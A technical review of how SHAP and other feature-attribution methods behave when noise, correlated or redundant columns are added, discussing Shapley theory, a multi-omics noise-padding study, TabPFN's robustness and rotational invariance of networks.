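A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if their values guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. One of their examples is a model with three yes-or-no features that outputs x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0. For the row (1, 0, 1), it outputs 0. The values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantee this, and {1, 2} is the only minimal sufficient set. Feature 3 is therefore irrelevant to this prediction, yet its Shapley value is 1/8 when all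 eight possible rows are equally likely.

Revealing x₃ = 1 changes the average output only in orders where x₃ comes before x₁. In a third of the orders, x₃ comes first and raises the average from 1/2 to 3/4. In a sixth of them, it comes second, after x₂, and raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. The Shapley value of x₃ is therefore 1/3 · 1/4 + 1/6 · 1/4 = 1/8.

The model uses feature 3, since it outputs 0 for (0, 0, 0) and 1 for (0, 0, 1). The feature is irrelevant only to certain predictions. A feature is unused exactly when it is irrelevant to the prediction for every possible row. An unused feature can never belong to a minimal sufficient set, because the set would still be sufficient without it. If a feature is used, some pair of rows differs only in that feature and gets different predictions. No set without the feature can guarantee either prediction, so the feature is relevant to both.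 The objection therefore doesn't affect noise features in a fixed-model test.

The same model also shows that a Shapley value of zero in one row does not prove that a feature is unused. For the row (1, 1, 1), feature 1 belongs to the minimal sufficient set {1, 2}, but its Shapley value is zero because a contribution of +1/4 after x₂ cancels one of −1/4 after x₃.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by the same researchers, proves that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three. The conflict can therefore occur in large tables too, but the proof doesn't show how common it is in trained models. Whether the conflict is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know which feature values guarantee the output should ignore x₃. But a Shapley value explains why the output differs from the average, and x₃ = 1 does make an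 output of 1 more likely when x₁ is unknown.

### When a small average justifies dropping a feature

Researchers often drop a feature if its average absolute SHAP value is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can discard a feature the model uses, even when the average is exactly zero. Their counterexample has two features whose values lie on a ring. The model clearly depends on feature 1, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. Computing SHAP values mixes values from different rows, which produces points off the ring, and Bhattacharjee et al. chose the model's outputs there so that the contributions cancel.

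The proposed remedy is to shuffle each column of the table independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values. The shuffled rows cover all combinations of the features' values. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination, the model doesn't use the feature on any of them.

They prove a bound for small but non-zero averages. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1 and the feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use the feature approximates the model with an average squared error of less than d²ε, where d is the number of features. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(4d²), which is 0.0025 with 10 features and 0.000025 with 100.

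The factor d² covers the worst case, in which all d features interact. When the features are independent, the model can be split into uncorrelated terms, one for each set of interacting features. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of the terms that contain it, each divided by the number of features in the term. An interaction among m features therefore contributes 1/m of its size to each one's Shapley value, or 1/m² once squared. If no term involves more than m features, the error from dropping a feature is at most m²ε. Unused features appear in no term, so adding them to a fixed model doesn't change m, although it weakens the published bound by increasing d.

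Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar result for KernelSHAP, with the bound d²(ε + η), where η measures how far the computed values are from the values KernelSHAP would approach with unlimited data. The result holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values poorly. But in a wide table, the factor d² magnifies η as well. With 100 features, an η of 0.0001 makes the bound at least 1, which is too large to justify dropping even an unused feature.

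The bound applies to the average error over shuffled rows. If the real features are strongly correlated, actual rows can be rare among the shuffled ones, and the error on them could be much larger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the shuffle as a correction for people who already use SHAP to select features, but they don't recommend SHAP as the first choice for that task.

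## SHAP on a neural network given up to 4,000 noise features

Exact Shapley values stay the same if a model ignores the added noise columns, but a neural network retrained with those columns may use them. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, published by researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in July 2025, includes a test with this kind of retraining on real biological data. The data cover 138 metabolites (the small molecules that cells produce and consume) and 4,896 proteins, measured in 60 samples from a study of influenza-infected cells.

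The researchers added 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 4,000 noise features to the metabolites and none to the proteins, then trained ten networks at each level. They drew the noise from normal distributions with means and variances matched to those of the real features, so the result doesn't depend on the units of measurement, whereas with N(0,1) noise it might.

Each network has one branch for metabolites and one for proteins, and combines their outputs into a single prediction. The researchers explained the networks with DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's fast method for approximating SHAP values in neural networks. It compares the network's output for a sample with its output for a background row, then passes the difference back layer by layer, dividing it among the contributing units. An input's attribution is its share of this difference, averaged over the background rows.

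To compare rankings, the researchers used Sebastiano Vigna's weighted version of Kendall's tau, in which the top of the ranking counts for more. In its usual form, the pair of features ranked i and j has a weight of 1/i + 1/j, and

weighted tau = (weight of pairs in the same order − weight of pairs in the opposite order) / total weight.

With ten features, swapping the top two lowers weighted tau from 1 to 0.89, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.98. Ordinary tau falls to 0.96 in both cases.

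Agreement with the original ranking fell steadily as the researchers added noise. They suspect that deep networks will learn any combination of features that reduces the training error, so each extra noise feature gives the network more spurious patterns to fit.

### Changing the size of the layers

The researchers also tested whether layer size mattered. In the "static" scheme, the layers kept the same size at every noise level. In the "dynamic" scheme, the metabolite branch grew as its input widened, while the protein branch shrank. The metabolite branch always started with layers of 64 units, and the protein branch with layers of either 128 or 512.

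When the protein branch started with 128 units, the dynamic resizing scheme made the rankings more stable, but test performance dropped. With 512 units, test performance stayed steady, but resizing barely improved the stability of the rankings.

The researchers suggest that a smaller network may be less able to exploit noise. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because the noise enters only the metabolite branch, which started at 64 units in both cases and grew under the dynamic scheme. The protein branch, whose starting size made the difference, receives no noise, so its size can only matter indirectly, for example by changing how much each branch contributes to the prediction. A protein branch that shrinks from 128 units may also lose useful information, which would explain why the model with more stable rankings performed worse on the test set.

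### How much the rankings vary without noise

Networks trained on the same data can give different feature rankings just because they start from different random weights. In a comparison of 351 biomolecules, even those with the best average ranks ranged from the top 1 per cent to near the middle in individual runs. Others usually ranked low but occasionally came near the top.

The baseline for measuring the effect of noise should therefore be the agreement between networks trained without it. Ten such networks form 45 pairs. If the median tau among those pairs were 0.5, and the median between noise-free and padded networks were 0.4, the noise would account for a drop of 0.1, not the full 0.6 difference from perfect agreement.

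SHAP rankings often differ a lot between training runs of a neural network. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training runs, with no added noise. It measured the overlap between two runs' top five features as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, so two lists that share three features score 0.43. The overlap averaged 0.38 for a simple neural network, compared with 0.76 and 0.80 for two tree ensembles.

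Over the full ranking, however, the tree ensembles' average rank correlations were only 0.76 to 0.79, because many features had importances near zero and their order was mostly random. Adding noise features creates more importances near zero, so if a test ranks the noise along with the real features, agreement could fall even if the top of the ranking stays the same.

Explaining different rows can also make it look as if the model has changed. In an experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 37 per cent of feature pairs had an unstable order across 50 runs that each split the rows differently into training and test sets. The figure was 23 per cent when the split was fixed and only the training seed varied. The paper attributes the difference to the changing test rows, but a new split also changes the training rows. With only 60 samples, both changes could have large effects.

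The influenza results also depend on whether the two branches are ranked separately or together. Among the metabolites alone, the pattern of variation between runs did not seem to depend on the added noise. But when the Pacific Northwest researchers ranked the real features of both branches together, the top metabolites fell in the ranking as noise increased. That could happen even if the metabolites kept the same order among themselves. For example, if noise halved every metabolite's attribution, many proteins would then rank above them. Reporting tau within each branch, along with each branch's share of total attribution, would distinguish reordering within a branch from a shift in attribution between branches.

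### What a network can learn from 60 samples

With so few samples, a network can fit noise in many ways. Even before noise features were added, a linear model with 138 metabolites could perfectly fit any assignment of labels to 60 samples, provided no sample's measurements were an exact linear combination of the other samples' measurements. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network has found real signal.

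The table shows how the opportunities grow. The second column gives the expected size of the largest chance correlation between a noise feature and the target across all 60 samples. The third gives the noise features' share of the variation that reaches the first hidden layer of the metabolite branch before training, assuming standardised features and initial weights drawn from the same distribution. The last gives the number of weights between the inputs and that layer when it has 64 units.

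| Noise features | Largest chance correlation | Noise share before training | First-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 42% | 15,232 |
| 500 | 0.41 | 78% | 40,832 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 88% | 72,832 |
| 2,500 | 0.46 | 95% | 168,832 |
| 4,000 | 0.47 | 97% | 264,832 |

A correlation of 0.47 is high enough for a network to use a noise feature in its predictions. The correlations would be higher on the training rows because there are fewer than 60 of them. With 48 training rows, for example, the largest of 4,000 correlations would be about 0.52.

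A network can also depend on noise without having learned anything from it. Plain gradient descent changes the weights into a hidden unit only by adding multiples of the training rows. With 60 rows, it can change those weights in at most 60 independent directions, out of 4,138 in the widest metabolite branch. In the remaining directions, the weights keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. Optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's steps separately, so this limit doesn't hold exactly for them, but they still learn from the same 60 rows.

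On a new sample, the noise values pass through these leftover weights and change the output. An attribution to a noise feature can therefore be accurate even if the network never learned a chance pattern in that feature. The leftover weights differ between runs, so they would also make the explanations vary.

### When the model and the explanation fail together

Simulated data give clearer evidence that the model matters. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) retrained networks on tables with 1,000 rows and up to 2,048 features. All features were uniform random numbers, and only two to six determined the class. In the RING data, one class forms a ring in the plane of two features. In the XOR data, the class depends on whether two features fall on the same side of their midpoints. Two further datasets combine these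 patterns, and one of these also adds a linear part.

For each dataset with p predictive features, the researchers counted how many of those features ranked in the top p. They applied ten attribution methods, including sampled Shapley values, to the same kind of network, and used SHAP's tree algorithm on a random forest. The table gives averages over all dataset widths, including the narrowest, where every feature is predictive and so any ranking scores 100 per cent. The last column shows what a random ranking would score.

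| Dataset | Ten methods on the network | SHAP on the forest | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RING | 30–34% | 100% | 18% |
| XOR | 55–58% | 40% | 18% |
| RING and XOR | 33–36% | 82% | 20% |
| RING, XOR and linear part | 53–55% | 78% | 25% |

Changing the attribution method moved the network's score by less than five points on every dataset, while switching to the forest made a much larger difference. The forest scored higher on RING and lower on XOR, where splitting on either feature alone does not help separate the classes. The networks' poor predictions seem a simpler explanation for their low scores than a flaw shared by all ten methods, though such a flaw is possible. On RING, with more than 32 features, the networks were close to random guessing, so there was little correct reasoning for any method to find.

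Passemiers and colleagues also trained the network on noise alone, without stopping early to prevent overfitting. With 64 noise features, it could fit the labels of all 1,000 rows. They relate this to a rule of thumb that the number of features shouldn't exceed the square root of the number of rows, here about 32. The network also has more parameters than rows once there are 44 features, so a test with a single table size can't show which limit matters. For 60 samples, the rule would allow about 8 features, far fewer than the 138 metabolites in the original influenza data. LassoNet, a network that uses cross-validation to choose how many inputs to keep, did not fit pure noise even with 2,048 features.

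A change in training can move every attribution method's score at once. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023), an earlier version of the benchmark by Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, set the penalty on large weights at 0.01. The later version reduced it to 0.00001, and the scores of all ten attribution methods on RING rose by between 4.5 and 9.8 points. Other changes between the versions may have contributed, and scores on the two combined datasets did not rise consistently.

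*ChaosMining* (2024) found the same link between models and explanations in data simulated from 15 mathematical functions of one to ten features. By default, each table had 10,000 rows and 100 added noise features. The noise and predictive features came from the same normal distribution, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. The researchers varied one setting at a time, such as the number of noise features or rows, and retrained the networks. They then measured how many of the predictive features each of four attribution methods, not including SHAP, ranked at the top.

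The better a network predicted the function's true values, the better the attribution methods identified the function's inputs. Predictions and attributions both improved with more rows, fewer noise features and less noise in the target. Wider layers made predictions worse, possibly because the extra units memorised noise. This result fits the Pacific Northwest researchers' suggestion that small networks exploit noise less, but it would count against their dynamic scheme, which widens the branch that receives the noise.

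The score in *ChaosMining* compares an explanation with the formula that generated the data, not with what the network learned, so an accurate explanation of an overfitted network gets a low score. The best method also depends on the score used. Saliency, the plain gradient of the output with respect to each input, was best at ranking the predictive features first. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline, came closer to the correct values for its own method, which are calculated from the formula.

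### Separating a changed model from a failing explanation

The influenza experiment retrains the network at each noise level, so a drop in tau alone can't show whether the network or the explanation method is responsible. It would be easy to test a fixed model instead, by taking a network trained without noise and connecting the noise features to its first layer with weights of zero. DeepExplainer would always pass this test, because an input with zero weights contributes nothing at the first layer and gets an attribution of exactly zero, while the real features keep their attributions. Unlike with KernelSHAP, then, adding unused columns cannot cause errors in DeepExplainer.

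This makes a changed network the more likely explanation, but DeepExplainer only approximates Shapley values, and its errors could also have grown if retraining on noise made the network less linear. The most direct control would be to explain the same retrained networks, with the same background rows, using a slower and more accurate method such as sampling many feature orders. If the two methods agreed as well with 4,000 noise features as with none, the drop in tau would have to come from the networks. This would take a lot of computation, since one order through all 9,034 columns requires 9,035 evaluations of the value function, but a few samples at the lowest and highest noise levels would be enough.

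Redrawing the noise values in test samples, both before and after training, would also help separate the chance patterns the network learned from the effects of its random starting weights.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two sources of variation by first varying the training seed with the explanation settings fixed, then varying the background rows with the model fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, while the explanation method caused more on two datasets with about 45,000 rows. The influenza study has far fewer rows than any of these, which again points to the networks as the larger source of variation. However, Hwang and colleagues tested KernelSHAP and a method that samples feature orders, not DeepExplainer.

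Their results also show that explanations can vary between runs even when the model is fixed. On a heart rhythm dataset with 420 patients and 278 features, the top feature differed in 34 to 38 per cent of pairs of KernelSHAP runs on the same neural network. The runs used 100 background rows and at most 1,024 feature sets, and limited each explanation to ten features. The influenza study could avoid most of this variation by using all its training samples as the background for every explanation. DeepExplainer would then return the same attributions each time for a given network, so any variation between runs would come from training.

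One can also test an explanation method by retraining a model so that it has to use a known feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* does this for images by reassigning the labels so that the original features no longer predict them well, then adding a new feature that does. In a table, one could assign the labels at random and add one column that matches them. A network that predicts new rows accurately must then be using that column. If SHAP ranked the column low after 4,000 noise features were added, while test accuracy stayed high, SHAP would be at fault.

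Weakening the original features is essential. *AttributionLab* (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class, each with an object in the centre and another near the edge. Either object was enough to identify the class. The network classified both images correctly, even when it was shown only the objects near the edge, but its accuracy fell to 50 per cent when it was shown only the central objects, so it had ignored them. Infection may likewise change many metabolites and proteins at once, so two networks could rely on different molecules and predict equally well. Their SHAP rankings would then disagree, even though both could be correct.

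## TabPFN and other models that ignore noise features

When researchers added up to 4,000 noise features to the influenza data, the SHAP rankings changed, most likely because the retrained networks used the noise. Some models hardly use noise features, and a refit test of such a model can give much cleaner explanations. One recent model of this kind is TabPFN, a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) that predicts on new tables without retraining.

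Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe the second version of TabPFN in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained the network once, on about 100 million synthetic tables, to predict hidden target values. Given a new table with labelled training rows and unlabelled test rows, the network predicts the missing values in one pass. Its weights stay fixed, but the training rows are part of its input. Any added column can therefore affect its predictions, so a padding test of TabPFN works like a refit test.

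The network represents each cell of the table as a vector of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention mixes the vectors of cells in the same row, and a second attention step mixes those of cells in the same column. For each cell, the network scores the cells whose vectors can be mixed into it, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. These attention weights are positive, add up to 1 and set how much each cell contributes to the mix.

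### From 4 to 512 columns

*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) tested TabPFN on simulated tables with 1,500 training rows and 1,500 test rows. Each table had two informative features, and each class formed a single normal cluster in those two dimensions. The remaining features were noise, which scikit-learn's data generator draws from N(0,1). Hu and Ghelichi increased the number of noise features from 2 to 510, for a total of 4 to 512 features.

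They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random case from one class gets a higher score than a random case from the other. ROC-AUC stayed high at every width, and the two informative features always received the most attention. The table gives results from a repeat of the experiment with a different random seed. The last column is calculated from the attention ratio, the average attention on an informative feature divided by the average on a noise feature.

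| Total features | ROC-AUC | Attention ratio | Informative features' share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.995 | 48 | 94% |
| 32 | 0.996 | 159 | 91% |
| 128 | 0.996 | 264 | 81% |
| 256 | 0.997 | 228 | 64% |
| 512 | 0.997 | 168 | 40% |

Two harder versions gave similar results. With two clusters per class, ROC-AUC was 0.986 with 8 features and 0.984 with 512. With the classes closer together, it fell from 0.888 to 0.875, each with a sampling error of about 0.009.

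The study has no comparison model, which matters because the task is easy. In the first version of the data, TabPFN reached 0.974 with 8 features. A linear discriminant is a classical method that gives every column some weight. If 0.974 is the best possible score and both classes are normal with the same covariance, a linear discriminant would still reach about 0.93 when fitted to all 512 features. TabPFN did better than that, but only by about 0.05.

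### What the attention measures can show

Hu and Ghelichi used several measures of attention. Besides the ratio and the informative features' share, they recorded the average rank of the two informative features. Ranks start at 0, so the best possible average is 0.5, and TabPFN stayed near it throughout the noise sweep. They also compared the attention weights p with a reference distribution q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

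KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. For KL₁, q is uniform, so a high value means concentrated attention. For KL₂, q divides nearly everything equally between the two informative features and gives each noise feature a weight of 0.000001, so a low value is good.

KL₁ stayed above 0.2, which Hu and Ghelichi take as a sign of sharp attention. That threshold is low for a table with many features. With 512 features, KL₁ reaches 0.2 when the two informative features together get 9 per cent of the attention, assuming attention is spread evenly between those two and evenly among the other 510.

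KL₂ rose with the number of noise features. One proposed explanation is that TabPFN may favour one informative feature over the other, and another is that some noise features get more than their tiny reference weight. The first can't account for much, because an uneven split between two features adds at most ln 2, or 0.69. In the run in the table, even splits among the informative features and among the noise features would give a KL₂ of about 0.5 with 8 features and 3.9 with 512, and nearly all of the increase comes from attention on noise.

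Hu and Ghelichi conclude that the model doesn't shift substantial attention to random features. Their ranking results support only the narrower claim that no single noise feature gets much. In the three repeats with 512 features, the noise features together received 60 to 67 per cent of the attention. Attention weights can't be exactly zero, so the small weights on 510 noise features add up, much as LIME's small errors do.

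An attention weight describes how much of one vector enters a mix in one layer. Later layers can amplify or cancel that contribution, so the weight also doesn't measure how much a feature affects the prediction. *TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer et al., 2025) tested attention against a known answer by simulating wide tables and counting how many of the k predictive features ranked in the top k. Attention did about as well as a random forest's impurity importance. The paper averages the weights over all layers, whereas the ratios above come from the last layer alone. It advises caution in reading attention on real biomedical data.

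SHAP would have been a more direct test, but Hu and Ghelichi report it for only two tables. One was the 8-feature table, where the six noise features had negligible SHAP values. The other had 512 features, eight of which were related to the informative ones. Hu and Ghelichi did not compute SHAP values along the noise sweep, so we can't tell from their study how SHAP explanations of TabPFN change as the number of noise columns grows from 2 to 510.

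### Replacing noise with related features

In a second sweep, Hu and Ghelichi kept the total number of features at 512 and replaced between 1 and 128 of the noise features with functions of the two informative ones. They made each new feature by taking the square, sine or exponential of one informative feature, or the product of both, and then rescaling and shifting the result.

ROC-AUC again hardly changed, but attention did. In the repeat with a different seed, the attention ratio fell from 81 with two related features to 6 with 128. Sometimes a related feature displaced an informative one from the top two. The same happened with the SHAP values for the table with eight related features, where one informative feature stayed first and the other dropped out of the top two.

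A lower score for the original features isn't a failure here, because the exponential of a feature keeps the order of its values and a model can use either one to make the same prediction. The related features add nothing once both originals are known, but they are still clearly related to the target. The attention ratio groups them with the noise, so it measures how much the model attends to the columns that generated the labels rather than how well it ignores useless ones.

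### Why the orientation of the table matters

A decision tree splits on one feature at a time. If the label is 1 exactly when x₁ ≥ t, a single split on x₁ is enough to classify the data, and the tree splits on a noise feature first only if that feature's best split happens to give a larger gain than the best split on x₁. The first layer of an ordinary fully connected network computes weighted sums of all the features, so the network has to learn from the data which combinations matter.

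Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, makes this difference precise. A learning algorithm is rotationally invariant if, for any rotation matrix M, training on the rotated rows Mx and predicting for a rotated test row gives the same result, or the same distribution of results, as using the original rows. Fully connected networks trained with plain gradient descent have this property if their starting weights are independent normal draws. If the first layer has weights W on the original data, the weights WMᵀ give the same values on the rotated data, because WMᵀMx = Wx. W and WMᵀ are equally likely starting points, and gradient descent preserves this relation between the weights throughout training. With the Adam optimiser, the invariance is only approximate.

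Ng proves that any rotationally invariant algorithm needs many training rows on some problem where the label depends only on whether x₁ ≥ t. To reach an error rate of ε, the number of rows must be at least proportional to d/ε, where d is the number of features. Roughly, the algorithm learns the rule for x₁ no faster than the same rule for any other direction, and finding an arbitrary direction in d dimensions takes a number of rows proportional to d. Logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights (L1) is not rotationally invariant, and it can learn the rule from a number of rows that grows with log d. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies d by 100 but log d by only 3.

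Ng also tested the effect of adding irrelevant features, using simulated normal data with 100 training rows, one relevant feature and up to 1,000 features in total. The error rate stayed low even at 1,000 features with the L1 penalty, but it quickly approached 50 per cent with a penalty on the squared weights (L2), which preserves rotational invariance. Both models were linear, so sensitivity to noise features doesn't require a complicated network.

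The theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't establish how large the effect is in ordinary tables. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, measured it on real datasets with numerical features and at most 10,000 training rows. They added columns of independent N(0,1) noise, retrained the models and tuned each one by random search. The noise lowered the accuracy of a network similar to a plain fully connected one more than that of tree-based models. Neural networks also differed from one another, since the noise did less harm to the FT-Transformer, which first converts each feature into its own vector and so isn't rotationally invariant.

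Grinsztajn and colleagues also removed real features, starting with those that a random forest ranked lowest. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when up to half the features were removed. Trees trained on only the removed features predicted poorly, which suggests that most of those features were uninformative rather than redundant. If so, many real tables already contain something like noise features.

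Random rotations reversed the ranking of the models, so that the networks beat the trees. Ng's argument predicts that rotation hurts trees. If the features are independent and standardised, a random rotation of d columns gives each new column a typical correlation of 1/√d with x₁. With 512 columns that is 0.04, while the largest chance correlation between 510 noise features and the target can approach 0.1 with 1,500 rows. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it would have trouble telling signal from chance.

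### A search for rare particles

*Back to the Roots* (Finke, Hein and colleagues, 2023) combined noise and rotation in a harder task, using simulated Large Hadron Collider collisions. The classifier learned to separate about 120,000 events in a region of interest from 272,000 background events. Only 772 of the events in that region came from a new particle (the signal), and nothing else distinguished the two groups. The score was the share of signal events the classifier found divided by the square root of the share of background events it let through. For example, finding 30 per cent of the signal while letting through 0.04 per cent of the background gives 0.3/0.02 = 15, whereas random guessing never scores above 1.

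With four physics features, boosted trees reached a peak score of 15. Adding five N(0,1) noise features and retraining reduced the neural network's peak score to below 4, and with ten noise features no single network scored much above 2. With 50 noise features, the boosted trees still did better than random guessing.

Some models that split on one feature at a time were still hurt by noise features. With ten of them, the performance of a random forest and two older boosting programs dropped sharply, while a modern boosting method kept much of its original performance. Averaging many runs also helped the boosted trees considerably, because with so few signal events, each run depends heavily on how those events happen to be divided between training and validation.

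The rotation test used at most three noise features. Rotating the four physics features halved the boosted trees' peak score, and with three noise features mixed in, the trees did no better than random guessing. The network's peak fell by about 2 without noise and slightly more with it, but stayed better than random. It wouldn't have fallen if the network were exactly rotation-invariant, and the use of Adam may partly explain the drop. The trees' advantage thus depended on keeping the noise in separate columns, as a padding test does.

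### How TabPFN became robust

The first TabPFN did not ignore noise features well. In *TabPFN*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) added shuffled copies of real features to small real tables, at most doubling the number of columns. TabPFN and a fully connected network lost accuracy, while the accuracy of LightGBM, a boosted tree model, stayed relatively constant. The comparison models were not tuned, so the result shows that the models behave differently but does not rank them fairly.

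Two explanations have been proposed for why uninformative features hurt the first version of TabPFN. Its synthetic training tables had not included many such features, and it was less sensitive to rotation than LightGBM, which by Ng's argument should make irrelevant features more harmful. The lower sensitivity to rotation may come from the architecture, which turned each whole row into a single vector and so mixed the features at the first step.

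The 2025 version of TabPFN changed both the architecture and the training data. It represents each table cell separately, and some of its synthetic training tables contain features unrelated to the target. When Hollmann and colleagues repeated the test using shuffled real features as noise, the new version was very robust and the fully connected network again was not. Because both changes were made together, this comparison can't show which one mattered.

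Kolberg and colleagues come closer to separating them. They kept the architecture of the 2025 network and continued its pre-training on synthetic tables with many more features. The table compares ROC-AUC for predicting cancer subtypes in real patients.

| Cancer | Features | TabPFN, 2025 version | After wider pre-training | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 18,206 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
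| Colon | 17,261 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Glioblastoma | 18,614 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Low-grade glioma | 14,260 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ovarian | 14,229 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Exposure to wide tables clearly matters, and the robustness of the 2025 version of TabPFN has limits, though at feature counts far above the 512 in the TD Bank study. The experiment is less conclusive about independent noise, because most of the columns added to the synthetic tables were noisy combinations of existing ones.

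Kolberg and colleagues also added noise features to simulated genetic data. They kept the same set of variants that caused a trait and added more and more variants that had no effect on it. Their model and XGBoost, a boosted tree model, lost the least accuracy. TabICL, a pre-trained model that condenses each row into a fixed number of vectors, soon did little better than guessing. The researchers' first attempts to extend TabICL's pre-training as they had extended their own model's failed, so architecture may matter too.

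The TD Bank study used the 2025 version of TabPFN because its attention weights can be read feature by feature. Newer versions handle much wider tables, and the benchmarks in *TabPFN-3* (2026) go up to 20,000 features with 1,000 rows.

### When the explanation looks clean

If SHAP attributes almost nothing to 500 noise features when run on TabPFN but a lot when run on a fully connected network, it may have been equally accurate both times. TabPFN may simply have ignored the noise, so its result is little evidence of how SHAP would perform on a model that had fitted the noise. Explanation methods have to be compared on the same fitted model.

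As in the 2003 feature selection contest, good accuracy doesn't show that a model ignores the noise. In the linear discriminant example, ROC-AUC falls only from 0.974 to about 0.93, yet the noise features account for about 44 per cent of the variation in the model's score within each class. Redrawing the noise in TabPFN's test rows, but not in its training rows, would show how much its predictions depend on the noise.

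If the predictions hardly change, the model is useful for testing explanation methods because the correct attribution to every noise feature is close to zero, as in a fixed-model test, even though the model could have used the noise. Any attribution that KernelSHAP or LIME gives to those features is mostly estimation error.

### Training on the test

TabPFN has an advantage over a random forest in padding tests because its pre-training included tables with useless columns. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists uninformative features among the problems included in the pre-training of later versions. The synthetic tables used in pre-training also start from normal or uniform random numbers, so an independent N(0,1) column resembles the useless columns in them.

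Preparing a model for useless features is good design for prediction, because real tables contain many of them. The shuffled columns in the 2025 test came from real tables, so TabPFN's robustness isn't confined to normally distributed noise. But preparing the model for useless features limits what a padding test can show about it, because independent columns are the easiest kind to simulate and include in pre-training. A useless column that is correlated with a useful one, or an account number that rises with the date, could still mislead the model.

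Hu and Ghelichi call their explanation of TabPFN's robustness speculative, and suggest pre-training comparable models on different kinds of synthetic data. A simple version would train two copies of the same network, one with unconnected features in its synthetic tables and one without, and then give both the same tables with added noise features. If only the first ignored the noise, training on unconnected features would be the cause. The experiment needn't take much computing power, since the first TabPFN took 20 hours to train on one machine with eight consumer graphics cards.

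## Correlated and redundant features in place of independent noise

Few columns in a naturally wide table resemble independent normal noise. A hospital table may hold the same blood measurement taken at six hours of the day, dozens of yes-or-no columns, and a panel of tests that is blank for every patient who didn't need it. These columns contain overlapping information, and many weakly predict the target. How far the results of a noise-padding test apply to such a table depends largely on whether the experimenter retrained the model after adding the noise.

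### Adding one exact copy

Suppose a model's prediction is simply x, a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone adds a column c that repeats x exactly and retrains the model. Any model of the form

f = w·x + (1 − w)·c

makes the same predictions on every row of the table, whatever w is. The table below gives the Shapley values in a row where x = 1, with absent features filled in from background rows.

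| Model | Attribution to x | Attribution to the added column |
|---|---|---|
| x, with an unused noise feature | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5x + 0.5c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9x + 0.1c | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3x − 2c | 3 | −2 |

The last three models predict equally well, so the choice among them depends on the training procedure. A penalty on squared weights produces the even split, because w² + (1 − w)² is smallest at w = 0.5. A penalty on absolute weights excludes 3x − 2c but is the same for every w from 0 to 1. A random forest splits on one column or the other more or less by chance.

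If c is a copy of x, the model 3x − 2c equals x + 2(x − c), and x − c is zero in every real row. SHAP combines the x of one row with the c of another, so it evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data, where x and c differ. Independent noise can't cause this problem, because any noise value can occur alongside any real value.

The Shapley values of x and c add up to 1 for every w, so adding them recovers their joint importance. Permutation importances don't add up this way. With squared error, shuffling x alone raises the loss by 2w², so splitting the weight evenly between x and c cuts the importance of x to a quarter. If the model spreads its weight evenly over nine identical columns, each has only 1/81 of the original importance.

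Versions of SHAP that condition on the known features instead split the credit equally between x and c whatever w is, even if the model ignores c, because knowing c is as good as knowing x. Suppose c is an unused feature that correlates with x, and both are standard normal with correlation ρ. Revealing c first moves the expected prediction from 0 to ρc, while revealing it after x changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, ρc/2. At a correlation of 0.5, an unused feature typically gets a quarter as much attribution as x had on its own.

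A simulation in *MCIR* shows how large this effect can be. The output depended on four features of a household electricity table, and the other columns were either correlated proxies for those four or independent noise. *MCIR* estimated Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the output among the features using conditional expectations. On average over ten runs, the proxies received 66 per cent of the positive total, the four features that mattered received 33 per cent, and the independent noise received about 1 per cent. The estimates were rough, and some were negative even for features that mattered. Still, a test that checked only the noise columns would have found almost nothing wrong.

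### Up to 32 near-copies

The main redundancy experiment in *MCIR* adds noisy copies of one important feature to the same simulated electricity data. The researchers explained a random forest with SHAP's tree algorithm, permutation importance and their own MCIR score. This is a refit test, because they must have trained the forest on data that included the copies. Otherwise, SHAP's tree algorithm would have given the copies scores of exactly zero.

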